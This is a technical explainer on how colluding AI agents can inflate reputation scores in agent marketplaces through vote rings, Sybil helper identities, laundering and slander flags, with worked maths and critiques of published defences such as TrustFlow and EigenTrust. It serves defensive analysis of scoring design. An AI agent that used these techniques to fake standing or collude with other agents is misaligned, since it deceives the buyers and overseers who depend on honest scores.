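# Collusion, vote rings and flagging in reputation systems for AI agents

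## What are vote rings and flags in an agent reputation system?

A reputation system collects reports on how the members of a community have behaved and turns them into scores that strangers can check before dealing with one another. eBay's seller feedback score is a familiar example. Since 2025, researchers and companies have been building such systems for software agents. These agents are programs, usually running on a large language model, that carry out tasks for a user and can call or pay other programs. In these systems, a *vote ring* is a group of agents that endorse one another to raise their own scores. A *flag* is a report that an agent has misbehaved, and it can come from a person, another agent or an automated detector.

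### Why one agent needs a score for another

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an orchestrating agent that produces a financial report. It sends one agent to find market news and company filings, has another extract revenue and income from the filings, passes the figures to a third for trend analysis, and assembles the summary. Reputation hardly matters if one firm runs all four agents, but in an open market the orchestrator has to choose agents it doesn't know, and anyone can list a service under any description.

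Such markets exist on x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request as it makes it. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 66.1 million x402 payments, made by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent. Human shoppers can rely on brands, written reviews and the courts, but these are of little use to a program spending a cent. Hiring a third party to check each job does not work either, because a minimum charge of a dollar would be a hundred times the price of the purchase.

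The orchestrator looks up the agent's reputation score. *Reputation* here means the public, checkable record of an agent's reliability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes it from *trust*, the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular job. An agent with a good reputation may still fall short of the threshold for moving large sums. The paper also proposes transaction caps and compulsory oversight for agents with low standing, and little intervention for those with high standing. This gives agents a reason to fake a high score. An agent can inflate its own score somewhat by accepting only easy jobs, but collusion involves several agents working together to manipulate the data behind the score.

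That raw material consists of calls, payments and ratings, and a group that controls both sides of a transaction can fake all of it. Krishnamachari and Rajesh (2025) warn in *Internet 3.0* that colluding agents can call one another repeatedly and look important while doing mediocre work. Fake payments move real money, but a party that owns both the payer and the payee gets it straight back and loses only the network fee, which Ramji and colleagues put at 1.7 cents on average.

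Ratings have their own registry in ERC-8004, a standard for agent identities and feedback that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. By mid-May, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 feedback records across Ethereum and two other chains. The registry stops an agent's owner and operators from rating it. It compares addresses, though, and not people, so a second address gets round the rule. (Ramji and colleagues cite the same study for a total of fewer than 4,000 ratings. The two figures cannot be counting the same thing.)

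### Pooled ratings and propagation

The simplest way to turn reports into a score is to pool them. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes the classic versions, in which eBay subtracted negative ratings from positive ones, while Amazon and Epinions took an average. Such a score is easy to understand, but it gives every report the same weight, whoever files it. If ten real customers give an agent 2 out of 5 and thirty fake ones give it 5, the average is 4.25.

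A pooled system can weight its raters, but somebody has to decide how much weight each deserves. According to the text of ERC-8004 in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, most scoring is expected to happen outside the blockchain. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the manual of a programming library for the standard, states that whoever requests a pooled summary must list the clients whose feedback it should include, as a guard against fake accounts and spam. The requester therefore has to decide which raters to count.

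*Propagation* weights each endorsement by the endorser's own reputation score. The idea comes from PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a page is important if important pages link to it. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) applies it to payments between agents and gives an example with two services. One promises free tokens and attracts 10,000 newly created wallets that pay a dollar each. The other runs background checks for 50 established traders, who pay $5,000 in total. The first service ranks higher by number of payments and by total volume. The second ranks higher when each payment is weighted by the payer's reputation, because the new wallets have so little reputation that even 10,000 of their payments count for almost nothing.

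The numbers are invented, and the reversal depends on new wallets starting with a score near zero and on the traders' scores coming from a reliable source. The example leaves out an attacker who already owns a well-regarded wallet.

Propagation also assumes that trust passes along a chain, but this is only sometimes true. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car, but it does not follow that Alice should trust Eric with a child or a car. The same problem arises with AI agents. In the benchmark that *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines, one agent was best at phone tasks, another at Venmo payments, and a third at Spotify tasks. Some systems therefore keep a separate score for each topic, but one score per agent is enough to follow the arithmetic.

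### The update, worked through

Write *R_j* for the reputation score of agent *j*, and *w_ij* for the share of agent *i*'s endorsements that goes to *j*. Each sender's shares sum to 1. Each agent also has a base trust *T_j*, which it receives whether or not anyone endorses it. One round of propagation computes

R_j = α Σ_i w_ij R_i + (1 − α) T_j

To compute agent *j*'s score, the system multiplies each endorser's score by the share that goes to *j*, adds the results, multiplies the total by a damping factor α (commonly 0.85), and adds a little base trust. Because each endorser's shares sum to 1, an agent that doubles the number of endorsements it gives divides the same amount of reputation into smaller pieces.

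Suppose three agents each have a base trust of 1 and a starting score of 1. A splits its endorsement equally between B and C, B endorses only C, and C endorses only A. In the first round, A receives all of C's score, so its new score is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 = 1. B receives half of A's score, so its new score is 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.575. C receives the other half of A's score and all of B's, so its new score is 0.85 × 1.5 + 0.15 = 1.425.

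The second round repeats the calculation with the scores from the first. A gets 0.85 × 1.425 + 0.15, or about 1.361. B stays at 0.575 because A's score did not change in the first round. C gets 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.575) + 0.15, or about 1.064.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After round 1 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 1.425 |
| After round 2 | 1.361 | 0.575 | 1.064 |
| Where the scores settle | 1.163 | 0.644 | 1.192 |

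A and B have one endorser each, so a plain count would tie them. Propagation puts A far ahead because C's whole endorsement goes to A, while only half of A's goes to B. Each row of the table adds up to 3, so in this small market one agent's score can rise only if another's falls.

The scores settle because the update is a *contraction*, which means it shrinks the distance between any two sets of scores by a fixed factor. For example, the rule "multiply by 0.85 and add 0.15" takes 0 to 0.15 and 10 to 8.65, so a gap of 10 becomes a gap of 8.5. Repeating the rule moves both numbers toward 1, the *fixed point*, which is the only number the rule leaves unchanged. For a whole market, the distance between two sets of scores is the sum of the gaps between each agent's two scores. Each round multiplies that sum by at most 0.85, so the scores converge to the same values wherever they start.

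The fixed point is unique for a given set of edges, whether or not those edges are honest. Suppose that A and B agree to endorse only each other, while C goes on endorsing A as before. The update still converges, now to about 1.46 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.15 for C. B's score has more than doubled, and C's has dropped to the minimum although its work is as good as it was. The convergence theorem holds in both cases, so it is no evidence that any agent deserves its score.

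### Rings, fake identities and laundering

C's endorsement of A in that last case is an *attack edge*, an endorsement from an honest agent to a member of a colluding group. C need not have been careless, since a colluder may earn endorsements with real work. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, calls colluders who also deal honestly with outsiders "moles". Attack edges matter because they bring reputation into the group, while endorsements between members only redistribute what they already have.

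Five finance agents can form a vote ring by endorsing one another in a loop, where the first endorses the second, the second endorses the third, and so on until the fifth endorses the first. In *TrustFlow*, Seliuchenko (2026) ran such a ring, with 75 heavily weighted endorsements, in a simulated market of 50 agents. The ring gains because part of the reputation each member passes on returns to it, somewhat diminished, after going around the loop.

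A loop of transactions or endorsements does not prove that a vote ring exists, because honest agents form loops too. The three honest agents in the table do (A endorses B, B endorses C, C endorses A), and specialists who regularly subcontract to one another often will. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching a market's transactions for circular patterns among supposedly independent agents, which is a sensible first step, but the search is hard. Hoffman and colleagues note that finding a clique of a given size, a group whose members all deal with one another, is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case. Colluders who divide up the roles may not form a clique at all.

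The five finance agents might belong to five colluding companies or to one person with five accounts. In the second case they are *Sybil identities*, which one party runs and presents as independent. The update gives the same scores in both cases, but the remedy differs because a strict identity check would expose the single owner but wouldn't stop five real companies from colluding.

*Reputation laundering* hides where an endorsement comes from. A disreputable agent endorses a clean intermediary, which then endorses the intended recipient, so the recipient's record shows only a respectable endorser. Because reputation passes from the endorser to the endorsed, the first agent gains only if a chain of endorsements leads back to it or the recipient is its partner.

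### Flags and slander

So far, every edge has been an endorsement. A customer who buys a balance sheet from one of the five finance agents and finds that the figures are invented can withhold an endorsement, but the other agents in the ring will keep endorsing the seller. A flag lets the customer lower the seller's score.

Liars can use the same channel. *Slander* is a deliberately false negative rating or flag against an honest agent, and the five can file such flags against a sixth finance agent that competes with them. As Hoffman and colleagues point out, a system that accepts only positive reports is immune to slander, but its honest participants cannot report those who promote themselves falsely.

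TrustFlow, published by Seliuchenko of robutler.ai in March 2026, is the agent system that combines propagation with flags. It replaces the single score with a vector of an agent's reputation in each subject. It also filters each endorsement by the content of the interaction behind it, so a finance job adds little to a medical reputation. A flag enters the update as a negative edge, with more weight if the offence is severe or the reporter is reputable. The basic algorithm can run without flags.

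The paper's convergence proof is only a sketch, and one step is loose. That step assumes that the weights of the edges *arriving* at an agent sum to at most 1, but the normalisation guarantees this for the edges *leaving* an agent. For the scalar update, the result still holds if the gap is summed over all agents, as above.

More importantly, Seliuchenko lists as a limitation that attack resistance depends on the accuracy and timeliness of flags. Elsewhere in the paper, Seliuchenko credits the contraction, which needs no flags, with bounding vote rings. The two claims are compatible only if they cover different parts of the problem. How much does the contraction limit what the five finance agents could gain when nobody files a flag, and which gains can only an accurate and timely flag remove?

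## How much can a vote ring gain when reputation spreads through a graph?

A vote ring can multiply its members' combined reputation by at most 1/(1 − α), where α is the damping factor. At the usual α of 0.85, the limit is 6.67. A single member can gain far more than that at the expense of the others, and a group that registers extra identities or wins endorsements from honest agents has more reputation to multiply.

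### The bound on the group's total

Suppose the five finance agents endorse only one another. In every round some reputation still reaches them from outside their own endorsements. Call that amount *s*. The members pass it on to one another in the next round, when 85% of it survives, and again in the round after that, when 72% survives. Since a fresh *s* arrives each time, the group's total settles at

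s + 0.85 s + 0.85² s + … = s / (1 − 0.85) = 6.67 s

The fixed point gives the same answer. If *R(S)* is the total score of the group *S*, then *R(S)* = α*R(S)* + *s*, so *R(S)* = *s*/(1 − α).

The outside supply has two parts. One is the members' base trust, which the update multiplies by 1 − α. The other arrives over attack edges. Write *inflow* for the sum of each honest endorser's score times the share of its endorsements that goes to the group. Then

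s = (1 − α) T(S) + α · inflow

Suppose the same five agents endorse only outsiders who never endorse them back. No reputation returns to them, so their total is just *s*. Dividing the ring's total by this one gives the amplification factor, 1/(1 − α), which follows from the update rule alone. *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2004) addresses collusion in this family of systems, where the eigenvector is the set of scores that the update leaves unchanged.

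This argument has a possible gap, but the effects it leaves out can only make the true factor smaller than 6.67. When the members turn inward, they stop endorsing outsiders. This can only lower the outsiders' scores, so *s* stays the same or shrinks. And if outsiders would have sent some reputation back, the group's total without the ring would have been more than *s*.

In the three-agent market from the previous section, A and B have a combined reputation of 1.54 when they endorse only C and C endorses A. If A and B endorse each other instead, their total rises to 2.85. This is an increase by a factor of only 1.85, because much of the reputation they gave C was already coming back to them.

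The five finance agents can gain the full factor if each has a base trust of 1 and no outside endorsements. If they endorse only outsiders who never reciprocate, each scores 0.15. If they endorse only each other in a closed loop, each scores 1, since 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 = 1. The group's total score rises from 0.75 to 5.

A score of 1 is also the market average when every agent has a base trust of 1 and endorses somebody. So a closed loop with no outside support can lift its members only to the average. That may still help them a lot, because in a market where a few agents hold most of the reputation, most others score close to the minimum of 0.15, and an average score beats nearly all of them. To compete with those top agents, the ring needs either outside trust or a way to concentrate the group's reputation on one member.

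Few real rings are fully closed, since members who endorse nobody outside the ring look suspicious. If every member keeps a share φ of its endorsements inside the ring, and none of the reputation passed outside returns, the factor is 1/(1 − αφ).

| Share of endorsements kept inside | α = 0.5 | α = 0.85 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.33 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 4.26 | 6.90 |
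| All | 2.00 | 6.67 | 20.00 |

The number of fake endorsements matters only through the share of its reputation that each member keeps inside the ring. If each member endorses only its neighbour, seventy-five endorsements around a loop have the same effect as five, because the update divides every sender's endorsements by their total. A member that also gives 15 genuine endorsements has a reason to add more fake ones, because 15 fakes of the same weight keep half of its reputation inside the ring and 135 keep 90%.

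The table also shows how heavily the bound depends on α, which is customarily set to 0.85. Boldi, Santini and Vigna, in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, call this choice "eminently empirical" and point out that it lacks an analytical justification. A designer could cut the maximum factor to 2 by setting α to 0.5, but reputation from honest endorsements would also spread less far. After three steps, 61% of the reputation remains at α = 0.85 but only 12.5% at α = 0.5, so a good agent known only to other specialists would get little credit from the wider market.

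This analysis treats outsiders' endorsements as fixed. In a working market, a higher score attracts more customers, and some of them will leave endorsements, so *s* may grow after the ring forms. The bound limits the ring's return on each unit of outside trust, but not how much outside trust it can attract.

### How the gain divides among the members

Suppose one honest agent with a score of 1 sends its whole endorsement to the first of the five finance agents. After damping, 0.85 enters the ring in each round, and the ring's total rises by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. The size of the loop affects how this increase is divided among the members, but not the total.

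The first member collects 0.85 directly. It passes the reputation to its neighbour, and after five steps a fraction α⁵, or 0.44, of the original amount comes back to it. It then passes that on too. Its own gain is therefore

0.85 × (1 + α⁵ + α¹⁰ + …) = 0.85 / (1 − α⁵) = 1.53

In a loop of *k* members, the entry member gains 0.85/(1 − αᵏ). With two members and α = 0.85, 72% of the reputation comes back after two steps, and the entry member gains 3.06.

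| Increase in score | Loop of five | Loop of two |
|---|---|---|
| Entry member | 1.53 | 3.06 |
| Next member | 1.30 | 2.60 |
| Third | 1.10 | – |
| Fourth | 0.94 | – |
| Fifth | 0.80 | – |
| Total | 5.67 | 5.67 |

A colluder who wants to raise one particular agent should therefore keep the loop short. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) report in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that a two-member loop can often multiply a page's PageRank by three to four. The formula gives a factor of 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.60.

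Seliuchenko also uses the figure of 0.44 to explain why a five-agent ring gains little in TrustFlow. One trip around the loop shrinks reputation to 0.44 of its original size, and later trips add less and less. This correctly describes what returns to one member, but every other member has also held the reputation on the way round, and the update counts it in each of their scores. The entry member's gain is 1.80 times what came in, while the group's gain is 6.67 times that amount. The group's figure is the relevant one if any of the five would serve a buyer equally badly.

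### Helper identities

A ring spreads its gain among its members. A colluder who cares about only one agent can instead build a star, in which *m* helper identities all endorse that agent. According to *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2011), attackers who control only their own links do best when they all link directly to the target.

With a base trust of 1, a helper that nobody endorses has a score of 0.15. It passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. The beneficiary's score is

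0.15 + 0.1275 m

which grows with every helper. If the beneficiary also endorses the helpers, some of its reputation comes back, and its score becomes (0.15 + 0.1275 *m*)/(1 − α²). With 100 helpers that is 46.5, or 310 times the 0.15 that the beneficiary would have had alone.

This stays within the bound. Without endorsing one another, the 101 identities would have held a total of 15.15, and they now hold 101, again a factor of 6.67. But most of the beneficiary's gain comes from taking the helpers' reputation, and the helpers exist only to supply it. A bound on the group's gain therefore offers little protection if the group can add helpers at will.

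The result changes if the whole group has to share a fixed amount of base trust. The last column of the table shows this case, with a total of 1 split equally among the beneficiary and its helpers.

| Helpers | Base trust 1 each, no return endorsements | Base trust 1 each, beneficiary endorses helpers | Total base trust of 1, beneficiary endorses helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
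| 1 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.38 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 12.90 | 46.49 | 0.46 |

Here the first helper is useful because it forms a two-member loop with the beneficiary. Further helpers slightly hurt the beneficiary because they take some of its base trust and return only part of that trust.

Fixing the total base trust of the whole market is not enough to limit a vote ring's gain if that total is split equally among everyone who registers. Suppose one agent in a market of 50, with a total base trust of 50, registers 100 helpers. Each of the 150 identities now has a base trust of one third. The colluder's 101 identities hold 67% of all reputation without any endorsement from an honest agent, and the beneficiary alone scores 15.5. A fixed total limits a ring's gain only if new identities do not automatically get a share. Hopcroft and Sheldon recommend limiting what new nodes receive,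 or giving base trust only to a fixed set of known nodes.

In TrustFlow, an agent's base trust comes from its public content, weighted by engagement and quality scores, so an empty account starts with very little. How much this hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to produce convincing content and engagement, which the propagation formula does not affect.

### TrustFlow's convergence theorem

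Seliuchenko's explanation of how TrustFlow bounds vote rings depends on its update being a contraction. His theorem states that the update is a contraction with factor α for every damping factor between 0 and 1.

If three agents endorse only D, the weights arriving at D sum to 3, where the proof sketch allows at most 1. If two sets of scores differ by 1 for each of those three agents and agree everywhere else, D's two scores differ by 0.85 × 3, or 2.55, after one round. The largest gap between any agent's two scores has grown from 1 to 2.55, so the loose step in the proof sketch fails if distance means the largest gap.

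Summing the gaps over all agents fixes this. The sum was 3 before the round and 2.55 after it, which is exactly 0.85 times as large. This works in general because each sender's weights sum to 1, so a gap in one sender's score cannot grow in total when it spreads over many receivers.

TrustFlow is more complicated because its scores are vectors. The direction of an agent's vector shows its mix of subjects, and the length shows how much reputation it has. The paper calls its topic filter a *transfer operator*. The repaired proof still works if this operator is *Lipschitz-1*, meaning it never moves two vectors further apart. If it can stretch the distance between them by a factor of *L*, the contraction factor becomes α*L*.

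Seliuchenko claims that all the operators in the paper are Lipschitz-1, which is true of most of the basic ones. *Projection*, for example, keeps only the part of the sender's reputation that points along the topic, and projecting two vectors onto a line cannot increase the distance between them.

The *scalar-gated* operator multiplies the sender's whole vector by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the topic, or by zero if the cosine is negative. Seliuchenko argues that the distance between two vectors cannot grow because the multiplier always lies between 0 and 1. That would follow if both vectors had the same multiplier, but vectors that point in different directions can have different multipliers.

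In a two-dimensional counterexample, the topic points along the first axis and the reputation vectors are (8, 6) and (12, 5). Their lengths are 10 and 13, so their cosines with the topic are 0.8 and 12/13. The operator scales them to (6.4, 4.8) and (11.08, 4.62), which increases the distance between them from 4.12 to 4.68.

To find the worst case, write *c* for the cosine. A small change in the sender's vector can alter its length, its direction, or both, and a change of direction also alters the multiplier. Working out the derivative gives the square of the largest possible stretch as

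½ [1 + c² + √((1 − c²)(1 + 3c²))]

This has a maximum of 4/3 when *c*² = 2/3, at an angle of about 35 degrees. So the operator's Lipschitz constant is 2/√3, or about 1.155. At α = 0.85 the contraction factor is therefore 0.98, not 0.85.

The proof still covers the default setting, but only narrowly. Once α exceeds √3/2, or about 0.866, the factor passes 1 and the proof no longer covers this operator, although Seliuchenko states the theorem for any α below 1. The guaranteed convergence is also slower. Shrinking a gap to a ten-thousandth of its size takes at most 57 rounds at a factor of 0.85, but up to 493 at 0.98. In Seliuchenko's runs the operators settled within about a dozen rounds, so the worst case may be far from typical.

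The same problem is worse for an optional extra gate in the paper, which weakens an endorsement when its topic lies far from the sender's expertise. Seliuchenko accepts that this gate raises the contraction factor "slightly" but says that the guarantee survives. However, if the gate uses the angle between the two vectors, at the strength that worked best in the paper, and is combined with projection, the Lipschitz constant is about 1.20. The contraction factor is then 0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02. Because this is above 1, the argument no longer guarantees that the scores converge, although they still might.

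The bound on the ring doesn't require the update to be a contraction. It requires only that a transfer never makes a vector longer, and none of these operators does. Scalar gating can move two vectors farther apart, but it cannot lengthen either one. Any fixed point therefore obeys the group bound, with lengths in place of scores, even if it cannot be proved unique. Damping gives the single-score update both the contraction and the bound, so the two are easy to confuse.

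The operators can also tighten the bound. If a transfer keeps only a fraction *g* of the sender's reputation, the closed ring's maximum factor falls to 1/(1 − α*g*). Projection barely lowers this factor for a ring of finance agents that endorse one another for finance jobs, because their reputations and interactions point the same way. *g* is then close to 1, and the ring can gain nearly the full factor of 6.67.

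*Squared gating* multiplies each component of the sender's vector by the square of the matching component of the topic. TrustFlow's vectors have 384 components. If a topic spreads evenly over all of them, the operator passes on only 1/384 of the sender's reputation, and the ring's maximum factor is 1.002. Honest agents get equally little from one another, however. Seliuchenko reports that squared gating converges in 4 rounds where projection takes 12, and that each agent's final vector points almost exactly in the direction of its base trust. He treats the close alignment as the reason for the speed. A simpler explanation for both is that hardly any reputation is moving. (Real topics are not perfectly even, so the true fraction will vary.)

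### Ceilings for a Sybil cluster

Besides the convergence theorem, Seliuchenko gives an explicit ceiling for a group of fake agents. It includes a quantity *C*, the authority that an agent brings from outside the endorsement graph, such as the standing of its website or its reputation on another platform. The stated ceiling is

R(S) ≤ T(S) + C(S) / (1 − α)

Adding up the update over the members of the group tests it. Each round the group can keep at most α*R(S)* of its own reputation. It also receives (1 − α)*T(S)* in base trust, *C(S)* in outside authority, and α · *inflow* over attack edges. At the fixed point,

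R(S) ≤ α R(S) + (1 − α) T(S) + C(S) + α · inflow

and solving for *R(S)* gives

R(S) ≤ T(S) + [C(S) + α · inflow] / (1 − α)

The stated ceiling leaves out α · *inflow*/(1 − α). The ceiling is correct for the market as a whole, which has no outsiders, and for a cluster that no honest agent endorses. Once there is an attack edge, it can be far too low. The five finance agents, with a base trust of 1 each and no outside authority, have a stated ceiling of 5. If one honest agent with a score of 1 gives its whole endorsement to one of them, the ring's total score is 10.67.

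The omission matters because a competent colluder will look for attack edges. Each unit of honest reputation directed at a closed group adds 5.67 units to the group's total. If honest agents ignore a group of empty accounts, its total can only reach a low level, as Seliuchenko says, "regardless of internal edge density".

*Internet 3.0* has a ceiling that errs in the other direction. Krishnamachari and Rajesh rank agents partly by usage, with a calculation like the one above, and they prove that a colluding group's share of all usage rank is at most

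α + (1 − α) v_S

where *v_S* is the group's share of base trust. This ceiling does allow for attack edges. In fact it allows for the worst possible case, in which every outsider endorses only the group. If five agents in a market of 50 have a tenth of the base trust, the ceiling is 86.5% of all reputation.

Here are the three figures for the same five agents, in a market whose scores add up to 50:

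| | Ring's total | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in TrustFlow | 5.00 | 10% |
| Actual total with one honest endorser | 10.67 | 21% |
| Ceiling in *Internet 3.0* | 43.25 | 86.5% |

Krishnamachari and Rajesh call their result "Sybil non-amplification". The name overstates the result, because the theorem allows a group with a tenth of the base trust to end up with more than four fifths of the reputation. They acknowledge that collusion can make the group's usage share large. The ceiling with an explicit inflow term is more useful than either the theorem or that acknowledgement, but applying it requires knowing which endorsements came from honest agents, and therefore who is in the ring.

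TrustFlow's update multiplies base trust (*T*) by 1 − α but doesn't scale outside authority (*C*). Under the corrected formula, a unit of base trust therefore adds 1 to a closed ring's total, while a unit of outside authority adds 6.67. Colluders who can fake engagement or borrow a respected web domain gain much more from *C* than from *T*. Seliuchenko mentions an alternative that scales both by 1 − α, so that a unit of outside authority would also add only 1. The unscaled version does let an operator set the strength of outside signals separately from the damping factor, which helps newcomers with few endorsements.

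### Discounts that cancel

TrustFlow tries to give suspicious endorsements less weight. A *blind edge*, an interaction whose content the system cannot read, counts 0.3 times as much as an ordinary one. Endorsements between agents that appear to have the same owner also count for less, while an endorsement backed by a payment counts triple. Seliuchenko lists the payment and ownership rules among TrustFlow's defences against Sybil attacks.

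Whether the discounts work depends on when the system applies them. TrustFlow first computes raw weights, including the payment multiplier, and then divides each sender's weights by their total so that they sum to 1. Suppose the discounts also apply to the raw weights, before this division. A ring member gives two endorsements with raw weights of 30 and 10, both to agents with the same owner, so their shares are 75% and 25%. Multiplying both weights by a discount of 0.3 reduces them to 9 and 3, but the shares are still 75% and 25% because the division cancels the discount.

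Discounting endorsements within a ring changes nothing when all of a sender's edges carry the same discount, because normalising the weights cancels it. The discount does matter if the member also has an ordinary endorsement to an outsider. With raw weights of 10 inside the ring and 1 outside it, the member keeps 91% of its reputation in the group, and discounting the internal edge to 3 lowers this to 75%. The rule therefore penalises colluders who also deal with honest agents but has no effect on a completely closed ring, even though the closed ring gets the largest amplification.

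By the same arithmetic, one of the paper's comparisons holds only between endorsements from the same sender. Seliuchenko calculates that an attacker needs about ten blind edges to match one payment-backed interaction, because 3 divided by 0.3 is 10. But a sender that makes only one endorsement gives it a share of 100%, whether it is a blind edge or backed by a payment. An attacker with one blind edge therefore passes on as much as an honest agent with one payment-backed endorsement if their scores are equal (before any topic filter).

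A designer can avoid the cancellation by applying the same-owner discount *after* the division. A ring member would then pass on only 30% of what it otherwise would, and the rest would disappear. The closed ring's maximum factor would drop from 6.67 to 1/(1 − 0.85 × 0.3), or 1.34, and the score of each of the five finance agents would fall from 1 to 0.20. The update would still converge, since smaller weights only help convergence.

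This version would treat two honest subsidiaries of one company the same way as a pair of Sybil identities. It also works only when the system detects the common owner, which TrustFlow does through shared API keys, wallet addresses or registration details, so one careful person with five wallets would trigger no discount.

### Loops that look the same

The way a group's reputation changes with the damping factor α gives a weak clue that the group is a ring. Reputation that has circulated many times depends more heavily on α than reputation that has just arrived. Boldi and colleagues mention that PageRank's response to changes in α has proved useful for detecting link spam. If the five finance agents receive an inflow of 1 at both settings, lowering α from 0.85 to 0.5 cuts their total from 10.67 to 6. With no inflow, their total is 5 at either setting, so the test can't detect the ring.

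Even the drop from 10.67 to 6 is ambiguous, because an honest loop with the same edges would have the same two totals.

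## Can a different scoring rule remove the gain?

A different scoring rule can remove part of a vote ring's gain. The strictest rules allow a colluder about one fake vote per attack edge (a link between an honest agent and a colluder), or make the colluder pay honest agents a dollar for every dollar's worth of reputation it fakes. These rules measure trust from a chosen starting point, so an agent gets little or no score if nobody near that point has dealt with it.

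### Copying the whole market

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A *symmetric* function depends only on the pattern of endorsements, so swapping the agents' names changes nothing. A function is *Sybil-proof* if no agent can improve its ranking by creating extra identities. Hopcroft and Sheldon consider this a very strong standard.

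The proof works by copying the whole market. In the three-agent market from the first section, C has the highest score and B has the lowest. B's owner registers three new identities and has them endorse one another exactly as A, B and C do. The market now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give the fake C the same score as the real one. B's owner has moved from last place to a tie for first without any new honest endorsements.

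This attack works against any symmetric rule, and the attacker doesn't even need to know the formula. (A rule that gives everybody the same score escapes, but it is no use to a buyer.)

To get round the theorem, a rule has to treat some agents differently because of who they are. If only the original A, B and C have base trust, all three copies score zero, because no reputation enters their half of the market. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) also relies on a trusted starting point to break the symmetry between honest and fake identities. The starting point can be a fixed set of agents, which gives everyone the same ranking, or the buyer requesting the ranking, which gives each buyer its own.

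A starting point alone is not enough. Once an honest agent endorses a member of a ring, reputation flows in and circulates as before.

### Pre-trusted peers

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applies propagation to file sharing, where some peers upload fake files. EigenTrust uses the update from the first section but gives all the base trust to a few *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's designers. Each peer rates another by the number of good downloads it got from that peer minus the number of bad ones, and a negative result counts as zero.

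Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added colluders who always uploaded fake files and endorsed one another in a loop. When colluders made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake without reputation scores and about 10% with them. Much of that 10% came from honest peers, who uploaded a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. They concluded that forming a collective does not decisively raise the colluders' scores.

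Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls this evaluation flawed. In his tests, when a group of users gave one another the highest possible ratings, every member's score rose. A single user with 50 fake identities more than doubled its score.

The formula from the previous section, *s*/(1 − α), explains both results. The colluders in the EigenTrust simulation never delivered a good file, so honest peers gave them no trust. They had no base trust either, so *s* was zero and multiplying it by 6.67 gained them nothing. Traupman's attackers already had some reputation, and their loops multiplied it. Pre-trusted peers therefore remove the part of the gain that comes from base trust but not the part that comes from attack edges.

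Other simulations by Kamvar and colleagues support this conclusion. When 20 colluders among 53 honest peers uploaded genuine files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. Colluders did even better when some uploaded only genuine files and gave all their endorsements to partners who uploaded only fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, such a group caused about 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as the colluders who mixed genuine files with fakes. The peers that uploaded only genuine files are the "moles" from the first section, and customers have no reason to complain about them.

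Traupman also objects that EigenTrust throws away negative ratings, so a busy cheat can keep raising its score as long as enough customers are satisfied. His alternative, Relative Rank, compares each user's score with the best score among users who have received the same number of ratings, good or bad. A bad rating therefore raises the standard a cheat has to meet without raising its score. In a simulated market where 95% of users were almost always honest, Relative Rank increased the share of transactions in which both sides behaved well from 86.6% to 95.6%. The expected share would have been 96.0% if only those honest users had traded.

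EigenTrust isn't symmetric by the definition above, since swapping a pre-trusted peer with a stranger would change the scores, and the copying attack fails against it. Traupman calls it symmetric because every query starts from the same peers. His practical worry about the pre-trusted peers is better founded, because one corrupt pre-trusted user can create a whole ring of high-scoring fake identities. In his simulations, the fake identities that a pre-trusted user created had EigenTrust scores nine times as high, on average, as those that other users created.

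### Removing the benefit of looping back

Propagation can also be pictured as a random walk. A walker starts at an agent drawn at random in proportion to base trust and follows endorsements from one agent to the next. Before each step, there is a 15% chance (1 − α) that the walker starts again from a newly drawn agent. An agent's share of all reputation equals the share of time the walker spends there. A ring gains reputation because endorsements among its members keep the walker inside the ring for longer.

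Hopcroft and Sheldon split this share into two parts. Let *p* be the probability that the walker reaches an agent before restarting. Let *q* be the probability that, after leaving the agent, the walker restarts before coming back. The agent's share of reputation is then

(1 − α) *p* / *q*

An agent's own endorsements affect only *q*. A two-member loop lowers *q* from 1 to 0.28, which produces the factor of 3.60 from the previous section.

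They propose dropping *q* and using *p* as the score. This is called a hitting-time score because *p* determines the *hitting time*, the expected number of steps before the walker first reaches the agent. An agent can then no longer change its own score by choosing whom to endorse, and it can lower another agent's score by at most the reputation it was already supplying to that agent. Rearranging its endorsements alone can never move it past an agent that is at least twice as reputable.

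Fake identities help only if the walker sometimes starts at one of them. If a fraction ρ of walks start at fake identities, the probability of reaching any member of the attacker's group rises from *p* to (1 − ρ)*p* + ρ. With *p* at 0.02 and ρ at 0.01, the result is about 0.03. If no walks start at new identities, the attacker gains nothing by creating them, but giving every identity an equal share of starts allows the helper attack from the previous section.

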